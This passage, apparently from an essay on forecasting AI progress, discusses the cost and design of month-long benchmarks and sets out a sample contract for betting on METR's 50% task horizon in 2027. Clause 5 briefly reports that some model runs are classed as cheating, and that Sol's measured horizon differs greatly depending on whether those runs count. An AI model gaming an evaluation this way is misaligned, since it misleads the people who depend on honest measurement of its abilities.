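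The cost is more manageable than this suggests. At $100 an hour, four successful attempts at a month-long task would cost METR about $67,000 if nobody failed. If 61% of attempts succeed, METR would have to pay for an average of 6.6 attempts per task, or about $110,000. Thirty tasks would then cost $3.3 million, or $8 million if only a quarter of attempts succeeded. Even $8 million, though a lot for a nonprofit, is very little for the companies whose models METR tests.

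Newsroom America describes much longer tasks in METR's November suite, and these also count against the prediction. But their lengths are estimates, and the reader's requirements for a good benchmark included reliable timings from real people. The reader was probably too pessimistic about whether long benchmarks would exist, but may still be right about their quality.

More fundamentally, Cotra questions whether month-long tasks are a distinct kind of task. Teams routinely divide a month's project into parts, though they can't usefully divide the work of debugging a single failing test. She suspects that many long software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts.

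Two people could then bet on how reliably an agent completes shorter pieces of work. If a month-long project divided perfectly into 21 independent pieces of one eight-hour day each, and one failure ruined the whole, an agent would need a 97% chance of success on each piece to finish the project about half the time (0.97²¹ is 53%). METR can't yet measure success rates that high with much confidence. Cotra also doubts that the division would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

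Another way round the problem is to bet on tasks with precise specifications. A program can check a compiler, or a copy of existing software as in MirrorCode, however long a person would have needed to write it. Cotra thinks agents already have horizons of more than a hundred hours on such work. So people can bet on month-long tasks of this kind now. The sceptic's argument still applies to ordinary month-long jobs, where working out what to build is part of the work and no program can mark the result.

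The reader invited the *AI 2027* team to bet on whether a suitable benchmark would appear. The terms would be easy to write. For example, the bet could be that by the end of 2028 somebody will publish at least twenty tasks that each took people more than 64 hours to complete. This would settle whether such a benchmark can exist, but not whether AI would pass it.

### A sample contract

Suppose Ana and Ben want to bet on the 50% horizon at the end of 2027. Both assume it was 16 hours in April 2026. Ana expects it to double every four months, which gives 512 hours after twenty months, and Ben expects it to double every seven, which gives 116. They choose one threshold near each forecast and one halfway between them, measured in doublings.

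They also need a substitute measure in case METR can't measure horizons that long. Naam's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule also holds for the 50% horizon, Ana should expect the best model of December 2027 to score about 19 points above GPT-6 Astra, and Ben should expect about 11.

| Threshold on METR's chart | Substitute: points above GPT-6 Astra | Each party's stake |
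|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 10 | $50 |
| 240 hours | 15 | $200 |
| 480 hours | 20 | $50 |

The contract could read as follows, with the reason after each clause.

1. *Ana wins the stake on a threshold if METR reports a 50% task horizon of at least that many hours for any one model. Otherwise Ben wins it, subject to clauses 6 and 7.* Traders on the slowdown market had to ask which horizon counted and how to calculate a doubling time. A threshold in hours needs no calculation, and "at least" covers a result of exactly 120.

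2. *The three stakes are separate bets.* A correction moved Opus 4.6 from one side of 12 hours to the other, and with three thresholds one such change is less likely to decide everything. It also limits the damage if some range of long tasks turns out to be unusually easy for AI, as Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

3. *Any paying customer must be able to use the model by 31 December 2027, and METR must publish its figure by 30 June 2028.* This excludes restricted previews and gives METR six months for testing. The August market allowed two, and the new suite arrived twenty days too late.

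4. *METR's November 2026 suite counts for as long as METR uses it to test new models, and its successor after that. The figure that counts is the one METR shows sixty days after first publishing a result for the model.* The wait allows for corrections like the one to Opus 4.6, and the parties accept a new suite in advance instead of arguing about whether it is "substantially different".

5. *Runs that METR classes as cheating count as failures. If METR gives several figures for a model, only the one calculated this way counts.* Without this clause, Sol's horizon could be 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours. The clause favours Ben, because a model gets no credit for a task it could have completed honestly, so Ana might ask for slightly better odds.

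6. *If METR reports "at least X hours", Ana wins every threshold up to X. Higher thresholds remain undecided.* METR's figure for Mythos Preview was a minimum, and traders treated it as a measurement.

7. *The substitute in the table decides any threshold that clause 6 leaves undecided. It decides all three if METR publishes no horizon for any model released in the second half of 2027. Both scores must come from the same edition of the index. If Epoch AI has also stopped publishing it, each party keeps the undecided stakes.* METR's staff saw about a 40% chance that no comparable figure would exist for 2026. A plain void clause would favour Ben.

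8. *A named judge decides only what METR's and Epoch AI's pages show. Nobody may change the terms after signing unless both parties agree in writing.* One Manifold creator lowered a target while people were trading, and another explained the rules a month before the deadline.

9. *Each party discloses any unpublished result they have seen, and the other may then cancel.* OpenAI's staff reviewed METR's post on Sol before the public saw it. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but the reviewers still knew the numbers first.

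10. *Before signing, each party publishes a probability for every threshold and says how each result would change their view of AI's ability to do a month of ordinary work.* Kokotajlo's test gave one participant a reason to reconsider and the other none, and he learned this only because they told him before the results came in.
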